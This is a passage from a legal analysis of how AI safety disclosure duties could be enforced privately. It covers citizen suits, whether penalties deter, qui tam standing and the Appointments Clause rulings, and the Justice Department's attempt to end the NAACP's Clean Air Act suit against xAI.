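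Judge Jones's approach would also be harder to satisfy in an AI case than at Baytown. Texas makes refineries record every unlawful release and report the larger ones publicly, and Cottar matched what he had seen and smelled to those reports. A person harmed by an AI model has no such log, so she may never learn which skipped test mattered. She could obtain the developer's internal records only if her suit reached discovery.

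### Curing the breach before the suit

The developer that never published its framework faces a maximum penalty of $151 million on 1 June. Under *Steel Co.*, it can defeat the researcher's claim to all of that by publishing on 30 May, unless she can show that another breach is likely. The developer then pays only for writing a document it should have written anyway, and it has had the use of that money and staff time for five months.

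A developer has little reason to publish on time if it can wait for a notice letter and then comply within 60 days. Most breaches will never produce a letter, since somebody has to notice the gap, have a reason to care and find a lawyer. Raising the penalty from $1 million to $10 million a day would make no difference, because a developer that always complies on day 59 never pays a private plaintiff anything. Only the threat of a suit by the Attorney General gives it a reason to publish on time.

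Notice letters still do some good. The researcher gets the document she wanted without going to court, and a developer that might have stayed silent for years complies within two months. Judge Davis regarded the notice requirement as a safeguard because it lets officials act first and keeps citizens in a supporting role. That tradeoff may be acceptable when the duty is to publish a document that is useful whenever it appears, but a cure after 60 days is worthless for a 72-hour incident report.

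The cure also has to be genuine. If the developer posts two pages of generalities on day 59, the researcher can argue that the breach is continuing because the developer still has not published a framework as the statute defines one. A history of last-minute cures would also help her. A plaintiff who can show that a developer has published late for three models in a row, each time after a threatening letter, should allege in her complaint that it will happen again, which the group in *Steel Co.* did not do.

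Skipped tests are harder to cure because the developer cannot go back and test a model before its release. It would need to change its practice convincingly enough that nobody could reasonably expect a fourth omission. Beveridge & Diamond similarly advises companies dealing with pollution to finish the corrective work and document it.

### Is the penalty large enough?

Suppose that the suit does go ahead. The deterrence argument still assumes that a penalty changes what the company does next, and simple arithmetic shows when that is plausible. A company that only compares costs will comply if

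*p × n × A > S*

where *p* is the chance that somebody catches the company and makes it pay, *n* is the number of violations the court counts, *A* is the amount for each one, and *S* is what the company saves by not complying.

A developer with revenue of $10 billion a quarter takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. If writing the framework first would have delayed a new model by a week, and the model adds 1 percent to revenue, the developer gains about $7.7 million by skipping the framework, ignoring costs. The next table shows how likely a penalty must be to outweigh that gain.

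| How the court sets the penalty | Penalty | Chance of paying needed to outweigh $7.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| One violation at the full $1 million | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| 92 days at the full amount | $92 million | 8.4 percent |
| 151 days at the full amount | $151 million | 5.1 percent |
| 151 days at 3.5 percent of the maximum | $5.3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
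| The developer's saving plus 10 percent | $8.5 million | 91 percent |

Counting each day of a violation separately makes the greatest difference. A single $1 million penalty cannot deter this developer, no matter how vigilant the enforcers are. With daily counting, a one-in-ten chance of being penalized would be enough to deter it, whichever judge's approach the court followed.

But judges rarely impose the maximum. The 2017 penalty at Baytown was 3.5 percent of the $573.5 million that the Clean Air Act allowed, and at that rate even the daily penalty would fall short. The last row of the table follows the 2021 judgment, which set the penalty at Exxon's estimated saving plus 10 percent, less the Texas penalties already paid. A company that expected a penalty on those terms would still profit from the violation, on average, unless it thought the chance of paying was above 91 percent. For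 the 2017 penalty, which added 50 percent, the threshold is 67 percent. The penalty in *Laidlaw* was an even weaker deterrent, since it was well below what the company had saved.

The real chance of paying is probably much lower. According to a brief that Judge Davis cited, citizens across the country filed an average of only four Clean Air Act suits a year against polluters between 2019 and 2022. A developer pays only if outsiders notice the breach, sue and win. If they notice 30 percent of breaches, sue over a fifth of those and win half the suits, *p* is 3 percent. These figures are invented, but each would have to be far higher to bring *p* near 67 percent.

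How a judge measures what a violator saved may matter more than the number of violations. Between 2017 and 2021 the count at Baytown fell by 78 percent, but the penalty fell by only 29 percent, because the judge based both penalties on the same $14.25 million, a sum he took from four projects that would have reduced pollution in general. Judge Jones wanted him to count only the part of the spending that would have prevented the violations for which the groups had standing. She compared Exxon to a homeowner whose plumber quotes for fixing a tap and installing a new water heater, when fixing the tap is enough to stop the drip. The Fifth Circuit split eight to eight on this question, with one judge not voting.

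The same question would arise over AI. If a developer skips a containment test because it never hired a safety team, its saving could be counted as the price of one test or as several years of salaries. The example statute does not specify which figure a judge should use, or even that savings matter.

In *Laidlaw* the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that a deterrent effect could become "so insubstantial or so remote" that it would not support standing. A developer with $10 billion in quarterly revenue could argue that a $1 million penalty deters it too little to support standing, and on the arithmetic it would often be right. The private suit might raise the developer's estimate of *p* from 3 percent to 50 percent, but if the most it can lose is $1 million and the gain is $7.7 million, it will break the law again anyway, and the plaintiff will be no safer.

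Courts have not asked whether the penalty, discounted by the odds of paying it, is larger than the saving from the violation. In *Laidlaw* the majority relied on the trial judge's finding that the penalty would deter. Judge Davis was satisfied once he saw that Exxon's violations had continued after the suit began, and Judge Jones accepted in a few sentences that the penalties could provide redress. The courts may have been wise not to make the comparison, because companies also care about their reputations and regulators' goodwill, and a manager who has to explain a penalty to the board may react more strongly than the sum would justify.

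It is unclear from Baytown how much penalties deter. Unauthorised emissions of the main regulated pollutants fell by 95 percent between 2006 and 2013, years before the judge imposed any penalty in the suit. Texas regulators' demands, Exxon's own spending and the threat of a large judgment may each have contributed. The judge refused an injunction partly because he thought the prospect of future penalties gave Exxon enough reason to obey. Justice Scalia had similarly said that companies respond to the threat of the next penalty.

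A developer would also take a risk by arguing that the penalty is too small to deter it. To prove this, the developer would have to show that it would rather pay than comply, and a judge who believed that would have good reason to move towards the maximum. The example statute leaves plenty of room to do so. If the law allowed only a single $1 million penalty for each breach, as California's SB 53 may, the judge could not go above that amount, and the argument might succeed.

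## Suits for a share of the penalty: assignment and the Appointments Clause

The plaintiffs in *Laidlaw* and at Baytown had to argue that a payment to the Treasury would protect them from the defendant's next violation. A relator does not need that argument, because she sues over an injury to the government and asks for part of what the defendant owes it. Congress passed the False Claims Act, the usual basis for such suits, in 1863 to stop contractors from cheating the government during the Civil War. According to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), private people filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the 2025 fiscal year. Qui tam cases produced about $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion the government recovered under the Act that year.

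### How a False Claims Act suit works

The Act covers anyone who knowingly sends the federal government a false claim for payment, or knowingly uses a false statement that is material to one. The defendant owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a civil penalty for each claim. The maximum penalty was $10,000 in 2000 and has since risen with inflation.

A relator files her complaint under seal, so the defendant cannot see it, and gives the government a copy with her evidence. The government has 60 days to investigate, and a judge can extend that period for good cause. If the government intervenes, it takes primary responsibility for the case, though she remains a party. If it declines, she conducts the case herself. The government can intervene later for good cause, and once it is in the case it can ask the court to dismiss her suit. A relator generally receives 15 to 25 percent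 of the proceeds when the government intervenes and 25 to 30 percent when it does not, plus legal fees.

Other rules reserve the bounty for people who bring new information. Once a relator has sued, no other private person can bring a case on the same facts. A court must also dismiss a suit based on allegations that are already public, for instance through the news media, unless the relator was the original source or the government objects to the dismissal. The citizen in the opening case, who read about the missing report in a newspaper, would fail that test, but an engineer who worked on the model would probably pass it.

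### Whose injury it is

Jonathan Stevens, a former employee of Vermont's environmental agency, accused it of overstating the time its staff spent on federally funded projects to get larger grants from the Environmental Protection Agency than it was due. The federal government declined to intervene in his suit. Stevens had lost nothing himself, so the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what entitled him to sue.

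Justice Scalia (2000), in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens*, identified two injuries to the United States. It had lost money, and somebody had broken its laws, which is an injury to its sovereignty. Both injuries belonged to the government, not to Stevens, the relator. Scalia thought that treating Stevens as the government's agent, like a lawyer working for a contingency fee, could not explain his share, because the Act gives the relator an interest of his own. It lets him sue "for the person and for the United States Government", remain a party after the government takes over, and make the government defend a settlement he opposes. The hope of collecting the bounty was not enough for standing either, since somebody who had bet on the case would have a similar interest.

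The solution was assignment, the legal transfer of a claim. If a shop sells its unpaid bills to a collection firm, the firm can sue the customers even though they never harmed it. Scalia read the False Claims Act as transferring part of the government's damages claim to the relator, who could then rely on the government's injury. No justice disagreed that relators have standing. Stevens, the relator, still lost because the Court held that a relator cannot sue a state under the Act.

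Scalia had dissented in *Laidlaw* four months earlier, yet his theory makes standing much easier for a relator to establish than the *Laidlaw* majority made it for the people living near the river. She does not have to show that the defendant will probably break the law again, so a company cannot defeat her suit by complying at the last minute, as the manufacturer in *Steel Co.* did. Nor does she have to connect each violation to a harm of her own, the issue that divided Judges Davis and Jones in the Baytown case.

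### Seven centuries of informers

The opinion also relied on history. Around the end of the 13th century, injured people in England began suing on the king's behalf as well as their own, because the royal courts mostly heard cases that concerned the Crown. Parliament later let people with no injury, known as informers, collect part of a fine, as in a 1331 statute against selling goods after a fair had closed and a 1589 statute on horse stealing. Some informers made a business of prosecuting people under forgotten laws. Parliament responded by repealing many of the statutes and restricting where and when informers could sue, but it did not abolish the last of these suits until 1951.

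The American colonies had similar laws. In 1692 New York let informers sue officers who neglected their duty to pursue pirates, and keep part of the fine. The First Congress, which met from 1789 to 1791, let informers sue for half the fine when someone failed to file a census return or carried sailors without a contract. It also awarded an informer the whole penalty when a customs official failed to post his schedule of fees, a rough 18th-century parallel to an AI developer's failure to publish a transparency report.

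Scalia called this history "well nigh conclusive" on whether a relator's suit is the kind of dispute federal courts may hear. In a footnote, however, he said the Court expressed no view on Article II. Justice Stevens, who dissented on whether relators could sue states, thought the history answered the Article II question too.

The footnote matters because the assignment theory makes the Article II problem harder. A relator has to argue that the government assigned her its claim, and if officials decline to intervene, she decides how to pursue it.

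### When the government wants the case to end

One answer to the Article II objection is that the government keeps the power to stop a private plaintiff's suit. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources, Inc.* (2023), a doctor accused a company of causing hospitals to overbill Medicare. The government declined to intervene, but after the parties had spent years exchanging evidence, it decided that the suit's burdens outweighed its potential value. The Supreme Court held, 8–1, that the government may seek dismissal whenever it has intervened, even if it first declined to, and that judges should grant the request in "all but the most exceptional cases".

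Justice Thomas dissented. As Dinsmore's *Supreme Court Backs DOJ's FCA Dismissal Power* explains, he read the Act to mean that the government loses the power to dismiss a case once it declines to take it over. On that reading, the government also loses control of a lawsuit over its own rights, which he thought raised serious constitutional questions. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Barrett, accepted the majority's reading but urged the Court to consider the Article II question in a suitable case. The majority's reading weakens the constitutional objection, because the executive can end nearly any relator's suit. The Justice Department now wants a similar power over the citizen suit against xAI.

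The Fifth Circuit clarified the extent of this power on 13 November 2026, when it decided Brook Jackson's case. Jackson had worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, which ran three trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported what she saw as breaches of the trial rules to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day. Her False Claims Act suit alleged that Pfizer had obtained authorisation for the vaccine with manipulated data. The government first declined to intervene but later sought to have the case dismissed, partly because it conflicted with public-health policy. Judge Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*, upheld the dismissal and wrote that such claims "remain the Government's to control".

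That decision should discourage people who want relators to sue AI developers because officials will not. An administration that prefers voluntary safeguards could tell a court that a relator's suit conflicts with its AI policy, and the court would probably let the government end the case. Relators would still help where officials lack staff or have not noticed a breach. The court also dismissed Jackson's claim that Ventavia had retaliated against her, because she had not adequately alleged that the Act protected what she was doing or that the company knew it did. An engineer who reports a skipped containment test as a danger, and not as a fraud on the government, could lose a retaliation claim for the same reasons.

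### Is a relator an unappointed officer?

The Appointments Clause objection does not depend on whether the government can dismiss the suit. If a relator is an officer of the United States, someone with constitutional authority must appoint her, but relators sue without any such appointment.

In 2019 Dr. Clarissa Zafirov sued her employer and related companies in Florida, alleging that they had sent Medicare false diagnosis codes to get higher payments. The government declined to intervene, and she continued the case. In 2024 the defendants argued that her role was unconstitutional. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle agreed on 30 September, becoming the first federal judge to strike down the Act's qui tam provisions, according to the National Law Review's *The Battle Continues*.

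In *United States ex rel. Zafirov*, Judge Mizelle used a test from *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), under which an officer exercises significant authority under federal law and holds a "continuing" position established by law. She wrote that the relator wielded "core executive power", and she compared relators to special prosecutors and members of the Federal Election Commission, who are officers and make similar decisions about whom to pursue. She reasoned that the position was continuing because the "office of relator" exists whether or not anybody fills it. She dismissed the suit because Zafirov was the only plaintiff and had no authority to sue for the United States.

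The Eleventh Circuit reversed her on 1 September 2026. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, Judge Branch (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that relators are not officers because their position is not a continuing one. She relied mainly on two 19th-century Supreme Court cases. In one, the Court held that a surgeon who examined applicants for military pensions, and might see fifty in a year or none, was not an officer. In the other, it held the same about a merchant whom customs officials brought in to value particular imports.

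A relator looks much the same on each point the court considered. Her role lasts for one case, however long that case takes. She receives a single payment if she wins, whereas an officer normally draws regular pay from public funds. Her duties are also personal, in the sense that no other private person can take them over if she gives up. (The defendants said that a relator who dies or goes bankrupt can be replaced. Judge Branch answered that the estate then carries on the relator's own claim.)

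The hardest precedent for relators was *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that an independent counsel, a special prosecutor who investigated senior officials, was an officer although her job was temporary and covered one matter. Judge Branch distinguished the case because the independent counsel, Alexia Morrison, was on the public payroll and had taken over her investigation from another lawyer who resigned. No statute uses the phrase "office of relator", and no precedent had found a continuing position by looking at a post nobody held.

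### The argument that the ruling is too narrow

Mintz's *Zafirov Update* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority. The court also assumed, without deciding, that the *Lucia* test applies to people who do not work for the government. It sent back the arguments under the Vesting and Take Care Clauses, which concern the president's control over relators. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* observes that control dominated the oral argument but plays almost no part in the opinion.

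The challengers can accept everything Judge Branch wrote and still object. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that only properly appointed officers could bring civil suits in federal court to vindicate public rights, and that the Federal Election Commission could not, because congressional leaders had chosen some of its members. If a relator's suit is of that kind, it hardly helps her that she is not an officer. Her status may even be the problem, because the features that kept her outside the Appointments Clause also leave the president with little control over her. He does not choose or pay her and cannot replace her. It would be odd if the Constitution required an appointment for Morrison, whom the attorney general could remove for good cause, but let anyone do similar work without one.

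Zafirov and the Justice Department argued that a relator exercises no executive power because she is a private party pursuing a private interest. That argument fits the assignment theory well for the relator's own share, but it explains the other 70 to 85 percent much less well, because she sues for that part on the government's behalf.

The historical argument for qui tam suits is stronger. In Bloomberg Law's *False Claims Act Backed by Judges Since 'Outlier' Decision* (2026), the Stanford law professor Diego Zambrano says that such suits "were legion before, during, and after the founding" and that nobody then thought they intruded on executive power. George Washington signed the census law that let informers sue for half the fine. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief U.S. ex rel. Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas LLC* (2026) answers that the English practice declined because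 of abuses and that the early American statutes do not support the modern Act. Judge Duncan of the Fifth Circuit, following Justice Thomas, answered instead that "historical patterns cannot justify contemporary violations of constitutional guarantees". According to Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Concurrence Finds FCA's Qui Tam Device Unconstitutional* (2025), he also stressed that the relators before him had litigated for seven years without government oversight.

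Judge Duncan's line is circular, because the dispute is over whether the practice violates Article II. The laws that the first Congress passed and the first president signed are some of the best evidence of what Article II allowed. The challengers have a stronger argument about scale. An informer who could collect half of a census fine had little power over anybody, whereas the relators' case now before the Third Circuit produced an award of $1.64 billion.

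That case, against the drugmaker Janssen, is the largest of several pending cases that raise the issue. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit heard argument on 18 March and then sent the parties to mediation. A settlement would leave the question undecided there. The Fifth Circuit is considering an appeal by Healthcare Associates of Texas from a $16.5 million judgment. A jury found that the company had submitted tens of thousands of fraudulent Medicare claims, which cost taxpayers more than $2 million, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center. The full Fifth Circuit upheld the qui tam provisions in 2001, so a three-judge panel cannot strike them down. But Judges Duncan and Ho have questioned that precedent, and ArentFox Schiff's *Fifth Circuit Judge Questions Constitutionality of the FCA's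 Qui Tam Provision* quotes Judge Ho's complaint that relators are "neither appointed by, nor accountable to, the President".

In May the Supreme Court declined to hear Eli Lilly's appeal, leaving the constitutional question undecided (Bloomberg Government, *High Court Rejects Eli Lilly's Challenge to $193 Million Award*, 2026). The relator had argued that Lilly raised the constitutional point too late, which may be why the justices refused. *Zafirov* has gone back to the trial court. The defendants had until 16 October to ask the Eleventh Circuit to rehear it and until 30 November to petition the Supreme Court (Holland & Knight, 2026), but by early December there was no public report that they had done either. Judge Mizelle has already described the relator's power as executive, so if the case stays with her she may well rule against relators a second time. Morgan Lewis expects the issue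 to reach the Supreme Court soon (*Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions*, 2026).

### Models that the government buys

Relators can already sue some AI developers, because the False Claims Act applies to anything the government pays for. Suppose a federal department buys a year's access to a model for $20 million. The contract requires the developer to run the containment test in its safety framework before every update. The developer sends twelve monthly bills and certifies compliance with each one, although one of its engineers knows that nobody ran the test.

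She could sue as a relator. If the court treated the whole price as the government's loss, the developer would owe three times $20 million plus twelve penalties, or $60.12 million at the old maximum of $10,000 per penalty. Her share would be about $15 million to $18 million if the government declined to intervene. The actual total would probably be much lower, because the department did receive a working model and a court might count only the difference in value.

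She would also have to prove that the developer knew its certificates were false and that the test was material to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays in full while knowing about a breach, that is very strong evidence that the breach was not material. If the department learned of the skipped test and still renewed its subscription, the developer would have a strong defence.

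The Act does not reach most breaches of AI safety law, because a developer that publishes no framework or reports an incident late has not asked the government for money. The Act also punishes people who hide an obligation to pay the government, so a relator might argue that a developer that conceals a breach is cheating the Treasury of the penalty. But the Fifth Circuit rejected that kind of argument in *Simoneaux v. DuPont* (2016), a case about gas leaks that a chemical plant had allegedly failed to report. It held that a penalty nobody has yet imposed is not an obligation. Congress would have to write a new bounty to pay relators for exposing breaches of disclosure duties.

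### A bounty where the Treasury has lost nothing

Suppose Congress amends the example statute to let any person sue in the name of the United States and keep a quarter of the penalty. The government loses no money when a developer fails to publish its framework, so it has no damages claim to share.

The wording of *Stevens* gives the developer its best argument. Justice Scalia wrote that the False Claims Act assigns part of a "damages claim", and Justice Ginsburg (2000), concurring, also described the relator's share as part of a claim for damages. A government that is owed money can transfer the debt as any creditor can. But any violation of any law injures the government's sovereignty. If Congress can assign that injury to anybody, the plaintiff in Hawaii who could not sue in her own name over pollution in Maine could sue as the government's assignee, and *TransUnion* would be easy to evade.

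Relators would answer that Congress has always let informers collect penalties for conduct that caused the government no financial loss. The First Congress offered them bounties in cases over census returns and fee schedules, where the defendants had taken nothing from the government. One of its statutes let an informer conduct a criminal prosecution for larceny and receive half the fine. The False Claims Act also imposes a penalty on each false claim even if the government spots the fraud and pays nothing, and Scalia called the Act's modern damages "essentially punitive". His opinion treated the early informer laws as a single tradition, including those that did not involve a financial loss.

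One appeals court, the Federal Circuit, has held that a private person can sue for a share of a penalty as the government's partial assignee. Federal law once let anyone sue a company that marked its products with a patent number that did not apply, for a penalty of up to $500 per offence, and keep half. Raymond Stauffer, a patent lawyer, sued Brooks Brothers over bow ties that carried the numbers of long-expired patents. A trial judge found that he had shown no harm to the government. The Federal Circuit reversed in *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), holding that a breach of the statute was itself an injury to the United States.

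On that authority, the AI bounty would probably satisfy Article III, although the precedent comes from only one court and predates *TransUnion*. The justices seem unlikely to deny that the United States is injured when somebody breaks its laws, since every criminal prosecution rests on that injury. They would be more likely to say that the government cannot transfer this particular injury to a private person, and the early statutes are the main obstacle to that conclusion.

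If the bounty were valid, it would allow plaintiffs to bring claims that they could not bring in a citizen suit. The figures use the maximum penalty of $1 million for each violation or day, and then 3.5 percent of that maximum, which is the share the judge in the Baytown case imposed in 2017.

| Breach | Citizen suit under the example statute | Most a relator could seek | Her quarter share | Her share at 3.5 percent of the maximum |
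|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework published 149 days late, just before suit | Fails unless another breach is likely | $149 million | $37.25 million | $1.3 million |
| Incident report ten days late | Fails unless another late report is likely | $10 million | $2.5 million | $87,500 |
| Three containment tests skipped, nobody hurt | Usually fails for lack of an injury | $3 million | $750,000 | $26,250 |

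The shares in the last column would hardly persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career, except perhaps for a breach of the framework, which is the one breach outsiders can see. A bounty open to anyone would therefore attract people who search websites for missing documents. Roughly the same thing happened with patent marking, where lawyers filed hundreds of suits over expired patent numbers on ordinary products until Congress abolished the bounty in 2011. An AI developer's framework may contain old promises that nobody at the company remembers, much like the forgotten laws that English informers used.

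The bounty would be easier to attack under Article II than the False Claims Act is, because a relator who seeks a fine for an unpublished document does only what a prosecutor does. A relator who recovers money that a contractor stole is more like a debt collector. The relator seeking the fine would still pass the Eleventh Circuit's Appointments Clause test, since she would have one case, one possible payment and no successor. A citizen who sues without a bounty would also pass, because she is not paid. The answer might change if Congress created a permanent panel of watchdog groups, paid them every year and let one take over another's cases.

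Even if a suit passed that test, the question of who controls it would remain. The example statute gives the government no power to dismiss a private suit, so a relator would have the same freedom from government control that troubled Justice Thomas in *Polansky*, and she would be using that freedom to punish breaches that had cost the government nothing.

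## Citizen suits and executive power: the NAACP's case against xAI

The Eleventh Circuit did not decide in *Zafirov* how much control the president must have over private people who enforce federal law. A federal judge in Mississippi faced that question in October 2026, after the Justice Department tried to end a citizen suit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs accuse xAI of violating the Clean Air Act, but if the president can stop their suit, he could probably also stop a citizen suit over a missing AI safety report.

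### Turbines on trailers

xAI powers Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines that sit on trailers in Southaven, just across the Mississippi border. State regulators told the company that it needed no air permits because the turbines were "temporary" and "mobile". In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite view of such turbines, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

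The NAACP and its Mississippi branch gave notice on 13 February that they intended to sue xAI, and sued 60 days later. They counted 27 turbines, which they said could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, puts the plant half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. By October there were 69 turbines, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

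The plaintiffs want the judge to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and proper pollution controls. They also want penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, payable to the US Treasury. A violation that lasted 200 days could cost xAI $24.9 million. xAI has announced a $20 billion investment at Southaven, so a shutdown would hurt it much more than the penalty.

### The government asks to end the case

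On 15 June the government asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it, giving its reasons in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated that xAI's model Grok was one of only three suited to critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. He credited it with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the conflict with Iran. He warned that a shortage of power or spare computing capacity could impair military tools that depend on Grok.

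The department also argued that the court should not review these reasons. It said that the executive decides whether to enforce the law, so a judge should dismiss the case without asking whether officials had decided wisely.

The Clean Air Act gives the government a right to intervene in any citizen suit, and the federal rules let a plaintiff drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint. The department reasoned that once it had intervened as a plaintiff, it could drop the whole case. But a plaintiff can normally drop only its own claims, not those of a co-plaintiff who wants to go on. The Clean Air Act has no clause like the one in the False Claims Act that expressly lets the government dismiss a relator's suit over her objection.

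When a statute has two plausible meanings and one raises serious constitutional doubts, courts usually choose the other. The department argued that a citizen suit the president could not stop would raise such doubts under Article II. xAI went further and asked the judge to hold the citizen-suit clause unconstitutional.

According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, the United States had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue for its dismissal. The Clean Air Act gives the right to intervene to the head of the EPA, whom the Justice Department had left out of its motion. The department added him in July, as Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*. The law professor Steve Vladeck noted that the department never argued that xAI was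 obeying the law.

### Two rulings in October

Chief Judge Debra Brown told the parties by telephone in August that she intended to refuse the dismissal. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) records that the government appealed on 18 September without waiting for her written ruling, treating her delay as a refusal. The Fifth Circuit would not pause the case, and Brown later called the appeal premature.

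Brown's written order of 19 October let the government join the suit but denied it the power to end it. According to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026), she reasoned that Congress meant citizens to be able to sue when regulators would not, and that it gave officials one way to block them, which is to file their own civil action and pursue it diligently. The EPA had filed nothing against xAI. Brown also found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would support the government, and did not share its constitutional doubts, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. She considered the national security reasons irrelevant.

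The NAACP could also argue from the history of the Act, since in 1990 Congress rejected an amendment that would have let the EPA take over the penalty claims in a citizen suit and end them. Brown gave this little weight, saying it showed at most what some members of Congress had believed about the existing law. She was right to be cautious, because legislators reject amendments for many reasons, including thinking them unnecessary.

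Four days later the government filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit. It asked Brown to declare that the case "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States", which she had just refused to hold.

On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, she held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan and that the citizen-suit clause was constitutional. In response to the Article II objection, she reasoned that citizen plaintiffs do not exercise the government's executive power, because they sue on their own behalf and in their own name for penalties that "redress harm to themselves".

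The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. On 30 November the government asked her to let it appeal, according to *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026). A losing party normally must wait until a case ends to appeal, but a trial judge can allow an earlier appeal on a legal question that controls the case and on which judges could reasonably disagree. The appeals court must then agree to hear it.

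### The challengers' argument

The department and xAI ask for different results, but they start from the same reasoning:

1. Suing a lawbreaker for a penalty payable to the Treasury is an exercise of executive power.
2. Article II gives all of the executive power to the president.
3. The president must therefore control anyone who exercises it, and control includes the power to decide that nobody should sue.
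4. The Clean Air Act, as Judge Brown reads it, lets a citizen sue over the president's objection.
5. So a court must either find a power of dismissal in the Act or strike the clause down.

The Supreme Court has largely accepted that the president holds all of the executive power. Two weeks after the department's motion, it decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although a 1914 law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. By six votes to three, the justices held that Congress could not restrict her removal and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected such officials. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent”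 Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

*Slaughter* is about officials, but the challengers can use it to question the NAACP's suit. A president nominates FTC commissioners and the Senate confirms them. If they cannot sue lawbreakers without answering to the president, the challengers can ask why the NAACP, which nobody nominated or confirmed, can. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* lists the authority to sue in federal court among the executive powers that such commissions hold.

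The natural reply is that the FTC sues for the public while the NAACP sues for its members. Private people sue in federal court every day without exercising executive power, so the authority to sue is not inherently executive. *Slaughter* settles who must control the government's lawyers but leaves open whether a private plaintiff seeking a public penalty is performing those lawyers' function.

### Whose lawsuit it is

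To argue that a private plaintiff who seeks civil penalties is exercising executive power, the department relied on *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), in which the Supreme Court called the power to seek heavy penalties in court "quintessentially executive". But the official in that case, the head of a consumer-protection agency, sought penalties on behalf of the United States. Vladeck makes a similar point about *Polansky*, in which the justices let the government dismiss a suit brought by a relator, a private person who sues on the government's behalf. The government can end such a suit because the claim belongs to it. The NAACP's claim never belonged to the government, because it rests on its members' complaints that they are breathing polluted air.

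Suing in one's own name cannot be enough, because Congress could then avoid Article II just by changing the name on the complaint. The plaintiff must also be pursuing something of her own, and the department's best argument is that a penalty paid to the Treasury does not seem to qualify. The department conceded that Congress may let injured people sue under civil rights and antitrust laws, since those plaintiffs typically get relief such as back pay or damages. Sean Radomski of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, made the same distinction to the Associated Press, objecting to suits whose fines go to the Treasury but not to civil rights suits whose damages go to the people wronged.

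That distinction is hard to defend if the worry is about private people deciding whom to punish. A company that loses $1 million to a price-fixing cartel can recover $3 million under the antitrust laws. Much of the extra $2 million is meant to deter cartels, so the company is also enforcing public law, with a stronger motive than a plaintiff who collects nothing. Vladeck fears that the department's theory would eventually let presidents stop discrimination suits as well. The concession rules that out for now, but it would be more reassuring if the department had explained why the president's discretion yields only to private plaintiffs who get paid.

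The concession also shows that the department's constitutional objection is mainly to the penalty, while the harm it fears comes from the injunction, since only a shutdown would cut Grok's power. A court that accepted the objection could dismiss the penalty claim and still consider ordering the turbines to stop, a remedy that judges have long granted to people injured by a neighbour's pollution. The department replied that a right to dismiss must cover the whole case. That reply works only if the right exists, and the department's argument for the right rests on the penalties.

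The department also treats other private enforcers differently. In *Zafirov* it argued that relators exercise no executive power, although they sue in the government's name. It distinguishes them from citizen-suit plaintiffs because Congress has authorised relators since the founding and the government can dismiss relators' suits. Those may be good reasons to allow relators to exercise executive power, but they do not explain why the NAACP would be exercising it if a relator is not.

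Justice Kennedy's separate opinion in *Laidlaw* is more troubling for Judge Brown's reasoning. Kennedy reserved the question of whether Article II permits "exactions of public fines by private litigants". His doubt did not extend to injunctions. He joined the majority opinion on redress but still called the Article II question difficult, which suggests he did not think redress answered it. He may simply have been careful, since he noted that neither the parties nor the appeals court had paid specific attention to the subject. Still, a judge who relies on redress alone is using reasoning that Kennedy had before him when he left the question open.

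### Whether the president needs a veto

Even if a citizen plaintiff uses some executive power, it is not obvious that the president must be able to stop her. The department relied on *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which prisoners awaiting execution had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals. But unlike the prisoners, the NAACP is not trying to make an agency act, and the EPA remains free to take no action against xAI.

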